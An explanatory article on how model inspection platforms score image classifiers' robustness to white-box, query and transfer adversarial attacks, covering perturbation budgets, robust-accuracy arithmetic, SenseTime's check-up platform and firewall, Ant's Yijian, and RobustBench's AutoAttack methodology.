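# Model inspection platforms that score robustness to white-box, black-box and transfer adversarial attacks

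## What white-box, query and transfer scores measure

A model inspection platform is software that tests a trained machine-learning model for weaknesses before its owner releases it. The idea comes from vehicle inspection. In *AI Model Inspector*, a set of IBM Research slides, Chen (2022) described an automated pipeline that finds and repairs faults in a model, then certifies the result. Chen hoped to make such checks as routine for models as they are for cars. Technology Networks' *Cars Require Regular Inspection, Why Should AI Models Be Any Different?* makes the same comparison and cites a 2020 survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their machine-learning systems.

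As part of the inspection, the platform alters test inputs to make the model err, then reports how often the model still gets them right. It gives separate white-box, query and transfer scores because the result depends heavily on what the attacker has to work with. A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can do more damage than a query attacker, who can only send it inputs and see what it returns. A query attacker can usually do more than a transfer attacker, who has to develop the attack on a different model.

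### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model answer wrongly. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The noise changed each number in the image by 0.007, which they equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and which a person cannot see.

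Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces them to theoretical work from 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep image classifiers were also vulnerable to them. They also found that a change computed on one network could fool another trained on different data, and transfer attacks depend on this.

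Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the products. If the attacker shifts every input number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum grows by about 10.5, although no single number changes visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can handle grainy pictures and still fail badly under attack.

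This may not be the whole explanation, and a platform can measure the weakness without establishing its cause. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists several rival explanations and reports no agreement between them. Theorists were still working on the question in 2026, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

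### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. So every test sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change it allows. The altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and the double bars denote a norm, a rule that reduces thousands of small changes to a single number.

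Two norms dominate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as follows. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the image, so under an L-infinity budget the attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. (A third norm, L0, counts how many pixels have changed at all.)

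One change to an image can be smaller than another under the L-infinity norm but larger under the L2 norm. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours has 3,072 values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, moving every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an L-infinity change of 0.031 and an L2 change of about 1.74. Moving a single value from 0 to 1 gives a change of 1.0 under both norms. An ε of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified. The pixel scale must also be specified, since some software stores pixels from 0 to 1 and some from 0 to 255.

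Testers set these budgets for convenience, and real attackers need not respect them. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-limited attacks match real threats poorly, but argue that they are still useful because a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail wider ones. That seems right, so a bad score is more informative than a good one.

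### Three attackers

The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A malware author, for example, needs a targeted attack because only the label "harmless" is useful.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, black-box attackers have little or none, and a range of gray-box cases falls in between. Query and transfer attackers both count as black-box in this scheme, although they work quite differently.

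A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the model's error, and how steeply. In projected gradient descent, the attacker changes the image in small steps along the gradient and brings it back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights has this access, as does a thief who copies the weights from a company's servers.

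White-box tests make sense for closed models too because, according to NIST, they test a system against the worst-case adversary. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the defence works.

A query attacker sees only what the model returns. The realistic case is a cloud customer who uploads an image through a public API and receives a label, perhaps with a confidence value. NIST separates score-based attacks, which use the confidence values, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. With confidence values, the attacker can estimate a gradient by raising one pixel value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the two results. Chen presents this method as the core of ZOO, a 2017 attack.

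Naively estimating the gradient takes two queries per color value, or 301,056 queries for one full gradient of a 224-by-224 image. NIST reports that recent attack techniques can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, while Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that more than 100,000 was not abnormal. A platform that allows 500 queries per image tests against a different attacker than one that allows 50,000, so the query budget is part of the threat model.

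A transfer attacker creates adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and sends them to the target model. Suppose a firm adds a few layers to a public image network and trains them to sort its own product photographs. The firm keeps its finished model secret, but anyone can download the public network, run a white-box attack on it and try the resulting images on the firm's service. Building on public models is common and, according to NIST, growing. When a model adds layers to a baseline model, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to generate adversarial examples on the baseline and try them on the full model.

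Transfer scores depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary digit classifier and tried them on a second classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The second classifier got 19.6% of them wrong. When the examples were made on the second classifier instead, the first got 40.9% wrong. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against defended models and found that how closely the surrogate's robustness matches the target's can significantly change the success rate of transfer attacks. Advanced black-box attacks had limited success even against simple adversarially trained models. An undefended surrogate may therefore make a defended target look more robust to transfer attacks than a better-matched surrogate would.

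The term "black-box" alone is too ambiguous to label a score. The five "black-box" attacks in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) are all transfer attacks, but elsewhere the term refers to attacks that query the target model. Before comparing two black-box scores, a reader has to find out whether the attacks behind each one queried the target.

### Robust accuracy

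The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right after the attack:

RA = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i + δ_i) = y_i], with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

Here n is the number of test images, x_i is one of them, y_i is its correct label and f is the target model. The attack chooses δ_i, the change to that image. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model's label is correct and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts correct answers. If every δ_i is zero, the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right.

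The owner of a model would like to know a stricter figure, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public benchmark, calls this robust accuracy. An attack can try only a tiny fraction of the permitted changes. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can take up to 17 values, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits.

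For each image there are two outcomes. If the attack finds a change that fools the model, the matter is closed, because a permitted input exists that the model gets wrong. If the attack finds nothing, the image counts in the model's favour, but a cleverer or more patient attacker might still have succeeded. On a given set of test images the error therefore runs in one direction only, and the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. (Methods of certified robustness prove a lower bound instead, often far below the true value.)

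The gap between scores from weak and strong attacks can be very large. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks and fooled the distilled networks on every image they tried. Uesato and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), also warned that gradient-based attacks can fail for reasons that would not stop a more sophisticated attacker, a problem known as gradient masking.

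Running all three kinds of attack partly checks whether the white-box attack is working properly. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box robust accuracy should be the lowest of the three for the same budget. When it isn't, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to suspect a flaw in the white-box attack before concluding that the model is robust.

In Goodfellow's figures, a white-box attack on the adversarially trained classifier produced a 17.9% error rate, while examples transferred from the ordinary classifier produced 19.6%. The difference is small, but the white-box attack should have produced an error rate at least as high as the transfer attack's. The white-box attack took only a single step, and Carlini and colleagues say that nobody should rely on that attack alone.

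### One test, several percentages

Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 1,000 images. The model gets 920 right before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The platform then runs a white-box attack, a query attack and a transfer attack, each starting from the original images. The model gets 550, 700 and 820 images right, respectively. As is usual, the 80 images it got wrong before the attacks still count as errors, because an attacker doesn't need to change them to make the model fail.

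| Attack | Right after attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate among the 920 | Wrong among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 550 | 55% | 370 of 920 = 40.2% | 45% |
| Query | 700 | 70% | 220 of 920 = 23.9% | 30% |
| Transfer | 820 | 82% | 100 of 920 = 10.9% | 18% |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. For classifiers, it is usually calculated only over images the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 40.2% for the white-box attack. Li and colleagues instead define their white-box and black-box attack rates over all test samples, which gives 45% for the same run. The result can also be correctly reported as 37%, by counting only the newly misclassified images but dividing by the full 1,000.

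Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, which here is 0.92 × (1 − 0.402) = 0.55, or 55%. The most common mistake is probably to subtract the success rate from 100%, which gives 59.8%, nearly five points too high.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model classifies only 700 of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack, and the white-box attack breaks 175 of those. Its attack success rate is 25%, which is better than the first model's 40.2%, but its robust accuracy is worse, at 52.5%. The success rate favors the second model because it excludes the images that model already got wrong. A buyer who saw only success rates would pick the second model, even though it makes more mistakes both with and without an attacker.

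The first model's worst-case robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, may be lower than 55%. If the query attack fooled the model on 30 of the 550 images it got right under the white-box attack, it would get only 520 right under both, and its worst-case robust accuracy would be at most 52%. The platform has to keep results for each image to calculate this figure, because the three percentages alone are not enough.

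### The settings behind a score

Interpreting a robustness score starts with the norm, the perturbation budget ε and the pixel scale, because every model fails when the budget is large enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. They recommend plotting accuracy against ε. The curve also exposes faulty tests, since accuracy that rises as the budget grows means something is wrong with the attack.

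The report has to name the attack and state how much effort it used. For white-box attacks, effort is measured in steps. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient attacks on common image sets with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and they suggest doubling the number to check whether the attack succeeds on more images. For query attacks, the report has to state the query budget and whether the attacker received confidence values or only labels. For transfer attacks, it has to identify the surrogate model and how it was trained.

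Finally, the score depends on which images are in the test set, how many there are, and whether the tester discarded those the model misclassified before the attack. With 1,000 randomly drawn images, a measured score of 55% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either side, so a score of 57% for another model isn't enough to show that it is better.

A usable version of the white-box result above might give 55% robust accuracy and 92% clean accuracy on 1,000 randomly drawn ImageNet validation images, with none discarded. It would also specify the attack as projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

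## SenseTime's model inspection platform

SenseTime, a Chinese AI software company founded in 2014 and first known for face recognition, runs an inspection platform on its own commercial models. *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a report on making large AI models trustworthy, describes the platform in an appendix where companies present their own products, so the description is closer to marketing than to an evaluation. SenseTime wrote the report with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

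The Chinese name, 模型体检平台, means "model check-up platform", and 体检 is the ordinary word for a medical examination. The platform is part of SenseTrust, SenseTime's set of tools for checking data, models and applications, which was announced in July 2023 (SenseTime, 2023). Parts of the platform are probably older, since SenseTime (2022) listed "model examination" among the internal tools it had built and deployed.

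### From submission to diagnosis

According to SenseTime and CAICT, a user supplies a model and evaluation data, then runs the platform's tests with one click. The platform accepts models for image classification, object detection (finding and labelling objects in an image) and face liveness detection (telling a real face from a photograph, screen or mask). SenseTime says it has already validated the platform on many of its commercial models.

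SenseTime lists the check-up's five parts without defining them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings. Adversarial security, the part that could produce white-box, query and transfer scores, concerns adversarial examples. General robustness concerns accidental problems such as blur, glare or a dirty lens. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone planted during training, such as a sticker that makes the model accept any face. Interpretability is how well people can work out why the model gave an answer, and fairness tests compare its error rates across groups of people.

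SenseTime's two 2023 accounts differ on where these five checks belong. In July, SenseTime listed them among more than 30 dimensions in a test set for generative models. In December, it assigned them to the check-up platform for older, "small" models and described the generative test set separately. The difference matters because adversarial tests of chatbots use hostile prompts, while those of face detectors use altered pixels. The December account is probably more reliable because it is later and more specific.

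Users submit the model itself, so the platform could in principle run all three kinds of attack, though white-box attacks would require the file to expose the weights. SenseTime doesn't say which kinds the platform runs. Its written description doesn't specify any attack, perturbation budget, query budget, surrogate model or robustness metric.

The three tasks also need different definitions of a successful attack. In image classification, an attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label. An object detector returns a list of boxes, so the tester has to decide whether an attack succeeds when one pedestrian disappears from the list, when all of them do, or when a box shifts sideways. In liveness detection, accepting a mask is far worse than rejecting a real face. A detector tested on 1,000 real faces and 1,000 masks is 95% accurate if its only errors are rejecting 100 real faces, which makes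 some people try again, or accepting 100 masks, which lets in one impostor in ten.

SenseTime's detectors are in use at real entrances. SenseTime's *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021), a white paper on AI ethics, describes ticket gates on the Chengdu metro that recognise passengers' faces, check liveness and take payment, all in under 200 milliseconds. The company quotes a false-match rate of one in a million for the recognition algorithm. Such rates are normally measured on strangers who aren't trying to fool the camera, so a buyer can learn little from them about how well the system resists a deliberate attack.

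A useful diagnosis would give the three attack scores separately, since their urgency depends on where the model runs. A poor score against black-box queries is more urgent for a model behind a public API, while the white-box score matters more for a model inside a ticket gate that a thief could take apart. SenseTime's written description covers the tests and the repairs, but not the results the user gets back.

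### Hardening the model

SenseTime offers robustness training and an "AI firewall" to address the problems that a check-up finds. The robustness training is a code plug-in that currently consists of adversarial training and targeted data augmentation. According to SenseTime and CAICT, it is already part of the company's development process.

In adversarial training, the developer keeps making fresh adversarial examples against the model as it learns. The usual mathematical form is a search for the weights θ that achieve

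min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where L measures the model's error on one image x with correct label y. The inner part finds the worst permitted change δ, and the outer part finds weights that keep the error low even then. Data augmentation is simpler. If the check-up shows a detector failing in dim light, the developer adds darkened copies of the training images.

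Both methods change the weights, so they can raise the white-box score as well as the query and transfer scores. SenseTime says its training strengthens a model without any loss of accuracy. That would be unusual, because adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The company gives no before-and-after figures with the claim.

A retest after hardening can also be misleading. If the developer trained the model against the attack that the platform uses for scoring, the score may rise a lot while other attacks work as well as before. A fair retest would include at least one attack not used in training.

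### The AI firewall

The AI firewall checks each input before it reaches the model and filters out those that look like attacks. It requires no retraining. SenseTime and CAICT also say it needs no extra computation when it works with a "quality model" already in use, presumably one that checks whether an image is sharp and well lit.

SenseTime doesn't publish the design, but filters of this kind generally leave the model f unchanged and give each input x a suspicion score s(x). If s(x) is below a threshold t, the system returns the model's answer f(x). Otherwise, it rejects the input.

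A query attacker can only interact with the filter and the model together, and every rejected query leaves a gap in the attacker's estimate of the gradient. A transfer attacker's images carry noise from the attack on the surrogate, which the filter may be able to recognise. Adding a filter can therefore improve the query and transfer scores a great deal without changing the model.

A white-box attacker with a copy of f can attack it without the filter. Gradient descent on f works as before, so a model with 55% white-box robust accuracy still has 55%. To use the altered inputs against the live service, the attacker has to get them past the filter. An attacker who also has a copy of the filter can search for a change δ that fools the model and keeps s(x + δ) below t. This adaptive attack, meaning one designed against a particular defence, is the test that would show how much the firewall adds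 against a well-informed attacker.

SenseTime's own claim is consistent with this. It says that the firewall effectively resists mainstream black-box and physical attacks, and doesn't mention white-box attacks. (A physical attack alters the real object, for instance with specially printed glasses, instead of the image file.)

SenseTime also claimed at the July 2023 launch that the firewall detects adversarial examples at a rate of "up to 98%", which suggests the best result from several tests. The announcement includes no test protocol, so it is unclear which attacks were tested, at what attack budget and on what data, or how often the firewall blocked legitimate inputs.

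The missing false-alarm rate is a serious gap. Suppose the filter catches 98% of attacks and wrongly stops 2% of honest inputs, and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, the filter would stop 98 of the 100 attacks, along with 19,998 honest inputs. Only about one alarm in 205 would be real, so a metro operator would probably loosen the filter or switch it off. A 98% catch rate would also offer less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of slipping through, 100 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

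Rejections make the scores harder to interpret. In the worked example of 1,000 images, the transfer attack fooled the model on 100 of the 920 it had originally labelled correctly. If the filter stops 98 of those 100, the attack success rate falls from 10.9% to 0.2%. But the filter would presumably also stop 98% of the 820 altered images that the model still labelled correctly, leaving about 16. Robust accuracy counts only correct answers, so under the strict definition it drops from 82% to under 2%. A platform that tests a model with its firewall on has to state whether a rejection counts as right, wrong or neither.

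### Reviews before release

SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* describes a process close to a release gate, which is a rule that a model may not be released until a test score meets a stated threshold. When work on a product begins, reviewers identify and grade its ethical risks and set requirements for controlling them. Before release, they check that the control measures "meet the early-stage requirements". After launch, the company regularly visits customers to confirm that use of the product has not triggered any of the risks.

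According to SenseTime, its products must meet requirements from the design stage. These requirements apply to control measures, and a reviewer could record that the adversarial check-up took place without asking for the score. The report's ethics section gives no attack classes, metrics or thresholds. An outside auditor examined the company's ethics governance that year, including its review platform, projects and standards, but the audit's listed scope does not include the inspection platform.

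The 2021 white paper includes a principle of "controllable technology", which requires AI to be verifiable, auditable, safe and reliable, among other things. It also says the company collects cases of AI products going wrong around the world and uses them to extend its risk checks. These aims are sensible, but a general principle of reliability does not specify which attacks a model must withstand.

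The newest document, SenseTime's 2025 sustainability report (*2025 年可持續發展報告*), is more concrete about testing. In it, the company describes safety tests before launch and a model evaluation platform. It also says that during the year it upgraded its benchmark system for the content safety and adversarial safety of generative products. Its stated aim is for launched products to meet high safety standards, which the passage does not quantify.

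SenseTime and CAICT say that companies developing large models commonly start by building a threat model from the design requirements and drawing up a checklist for the security review. A threshold would fit most naturally at this step. The checklist for an image classifier could require, say, 50% robust accuracy under a named white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the check-up could be used to determine whether the model passed. SenseTime and CAICT give no example of such a requirement.

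### Ant Group's Yijian

Ant Group, which runs the Alipay payment service, developed a comparable platform, Yijian (蚁鉴), with Tsinghua University. SenseTime and CAICT include version 2.0 in the same appendix and list Ant among their report's contributors, so that entry too is best read as a company's account of its own product.

Yijian's robustness tool takes text, images, tables and sequences. It has one component for adversarial attacks and another for robustness checks, and it tests whether an AI system stays stable and reliable under noise, attacks and faults. The wider range of inputs makes sense for a payments company, which has to judge transactions as well as images.

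Testing several types of data also makes the perturbation budget harder to define. People won't notice if an image's pixels each change by up to 4/255 in either direction. In tabular data, a fraudster can change the amount of a transfer but not the age of the account, so the test has to specify which columns the attacker may alter. In text, swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct. A single robustness score for Yijian would mean little without separate rules for what an attacker may change in each type of data.

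| | SenseTime's check-up platform | Ant's Yijian 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Data in robustness tests | Images, for three tasks | Text, images, tables and sequences |
| Robustness tests | Adversarial security and general robustness | Attacks, noise and faults |
| Repairs described | Robustness training and AI firewall | None |
| Attacks and budgets named | None | None |
| Robustness metrics and thresholds | None | None |

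Ant lists 7 dimensions and 20 indicators for Yijian's tests of how well a model's output is explained, and more than 200 subcategories for its safety tests of text and image generators, but gives no such count for robustness. Yijian covers more kinds of data than SenseTime's platform, but Ant's description gives an outsider no better basis for judging an adversarial score.

### What an outsider would need

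Reproducing either platform's score would take the usual attack settings and several other things:

- the exact version of the model, and any resizing or cropping of inputs before they reach it
- the evaluation data, with the correct labels
- the definition of a successful attack for each task and type of data
- for SenseTime, whether the firewall was on, its threshold, and how the score treated rejections
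- the attack code and its random seeds.

The data may be the biggest obstacle to comparing scores from SenseTime's platform. Users supply their own images, so two scores aren't comparable unless both users supplied the same ones. A developer might also supply easy images without meaning to.

SenseTime said in 2023 that it had made model inspection available through its "Open Platform on AI Security and Governance". An outsider who submitted a model there might get a score, but without the attack's settings they wouldn't know whether the attack was strong or weak.

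Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Customers don't want their models or their users' faces published, and publishing the firewall's exact threshold would help an attacker. The case for withholding the attack settings is much weaker, because strong attacks are already public. SenseTime or Ant could run its platform on a public classifier with public test images, then publish the settings and the result for each image. Anyone could then repeat the run, and no customer's model would have to be disclosed.

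## How RobustBench measures white-box robustness

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers launched in 2020, publishes nearly everything that SenseTime and Ant leave out. It tests every model with the same attacks and settings, and anyone can download most of the models and repeat the test. Its organisers started it because researchers kept publishing defences whose high scores later collapsed. The field had produced more than 3,000 papers, but according to the *RobustBench* paper, it was often unclear which defences worked and which merely made the usual attacks fail.

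In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same set of attacks on 49 models from recent defence papers, without adjusting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. The gaps don't require bad faith. Researchers had chosen and tuned the attacks on their own defences, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

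### Gradient masking

A white-box attack follows the model's gradient, so a defence can block it by making the gradient useless, without making the model more robust. Suppose a classifier first rounds each pixel value, from 0 to 255, to one of 16 evenly spaced levels (0, 17, 34, ..., 255). A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to move in, which makes the model look robust. But a change of 8 or less can push 240 of the 256 possible pixel values to a neighbouring level. An attacker can exploit this by running the full model forwards and skipping the rounding step when computing the gradient.

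The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three kinds of gradient masking, one of which is rounding. Another is randomness, which changes the gradient's direction on each run. The third occurs when a defence passes an input through a network so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for these effects in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the three researchers developed attacks to overcome each kind of masking. For instance, an attacker can average the gradient of a randomised defence over many runs.

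Defenders responded by running adaptive attacks on their own work, but often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen newer defences whose developers had attempted such tests and got past all of them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a problem for any platform that runs the same test on every model.

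Researchers often check a defence for five warning signs of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box tests use some version of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under an L-infinity budget, each step is

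x_{t+1} = P[ x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) ]

where x_t is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, α is the step size and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient ∇L, keeps only the signs and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection P pulls back any value that has gone more than ε from the original or left the valid pixel range.

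If a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, and the gradient stays positive, its value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, ignoring the random start. A fifth step would take it to 110, so P returns it to 108. The value can come back down if changes to other pixels later flip the gradient's sign. Under an L2 budget, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and P shortens the whole change when its length exceeds the budget.

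The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it rises as p falls.

Croce and Hein found that the result of a PGD attack depends heavily on the step size and that the loss tends to level off after a few steps, regardless of how far the attack has progressed. A 1,000-step PGD attack may therefore be hardly stronger than a much shorter one.

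### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that require no tuning. RobustBench adopted it as its standard test, and it was still the standard in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

The core of RobustBench's white-box test is Auto-PGD (APGD), an attack that adjusts its step size automatically. The first step is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far and searches more finely around it. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one,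 which keeps the large early steps from swinging back and forth.

AutoAttack runs APGD with two different losses because the attack can fail with cross-entropy alone. A classifier produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the three highest logits are 12 for the correct label and 9 and 2 for wrong ones, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but makes the probability of any wrong label so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and the attack stops.

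The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, max z_i is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, DLR is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 2) = −0.3. With logits of 1,200, 900 and 200 it is still −0.3, so scaling up the logits no longer hides a model's vulnerability. The loss is positive when a wrong label has a higher logit than the correct one.

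Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than the automatic step size did. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR loss.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label t. The numerator becomes z_y − z_t, and the denominator becomes z_(1) minus the average of z_(3) and z_(4). The attack repeats this for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, which covers every wrong label on a ten-label data set. Targeted attacks take longer, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons.

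The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than raising the loss within a fixed budget. It succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. The targeted form considers only the boundary between the correct label and one other at a time, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of labels. The fourth, Square Attack, is a query attack that uses no gradients and stops after 5,000 queries.

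RobustBench runs the four attacks in sequence, using each one only on images where the earlier ones failed. A small example in the *RobustBench* documentation uses 50 images and two of the attacks. The model classified 46 images correctly before any attack. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of them, leaving 27. APGD with DLR fooled it on one of those 27, leaving 26 of the original 50, a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images gave a robust accuracy of 58%.

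### The worst case, image by image

The final score is the worst-case robust accuracy over all four attacks. It can be much lower than the score under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. Here is an invented case with five images:

| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Right under all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
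| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | right | no |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

Real models seldom show such a large gap. Croce and Hein give the separate scores for each model they tested. The scores below, in percentages, are for four CIFAR-10 defences by Carmon and colleagues (2019), Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020), all under an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

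| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Worst case | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

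Carmon's model used adversarial training, and the white-box attacks give it roughly similar scores. Combining all four attacks gives a score only 0.01 points lower than the best single attack. On Wang and Zhang's model, the combined score is 1.84 points lower, a difference of 184 images out of 10,000. Pang's model shows why one attack is not enough, since a tester who ran only APGD with cross-entropy would have reported 89.48% for a model with no robustness. On Xiao's model, FAB did not break any images.

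Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the other three, which serve mainly as backups, fell more than 50 points behind on at least one model.

The RobustBench score combines white-box attacks with a query attack, Square Attack, so it isn't purely a white-box score. The standard sequence can't provide separate white-box and query scores, because it runs Square Attack only on images that the earlier attacks failed to fool. To report separate scores, a platform has to run every attack on every image, as Croce and Hein did for their table.

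### The leaderboard's rules

RobustBench has four leaderboards for adversarial attacks. Three use an L-infinity budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fourth uses CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. The CIFAR sets contain 32 by 32 pixel colour images, with 10 labels in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100, while ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 labels. A CIFAR score covers all 10,000 test images, while the documentation's command for repeating an ImageNet result uses 5,000. Separate leaderboards cover accidental damage such as fog and blur.

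Each leaderboard uses one ε, so its score is a single point on the curve of accuracy against ε that Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting. AutoAttack works at any ε. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, runs it at several values of ε on 1,024 images.

The organisers exclude three kinds of defence that tend to make standard attacks fail without making a model more robust. They exclude models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, as happens with rounding, and models that use randomness when they classify an image. They also exclude models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before answering, because computing gradients through that process is very hard or takes a lot of computation.

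The rule against randomness is the most debatable, because AutoAttack works against some randomised models. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and cut one such defence's robust accuracy from a published 52.8% to 26.3%. The organisers object partly because robust accuracy loses its usual meaning if a model labels the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. They say they will relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists for these defences.

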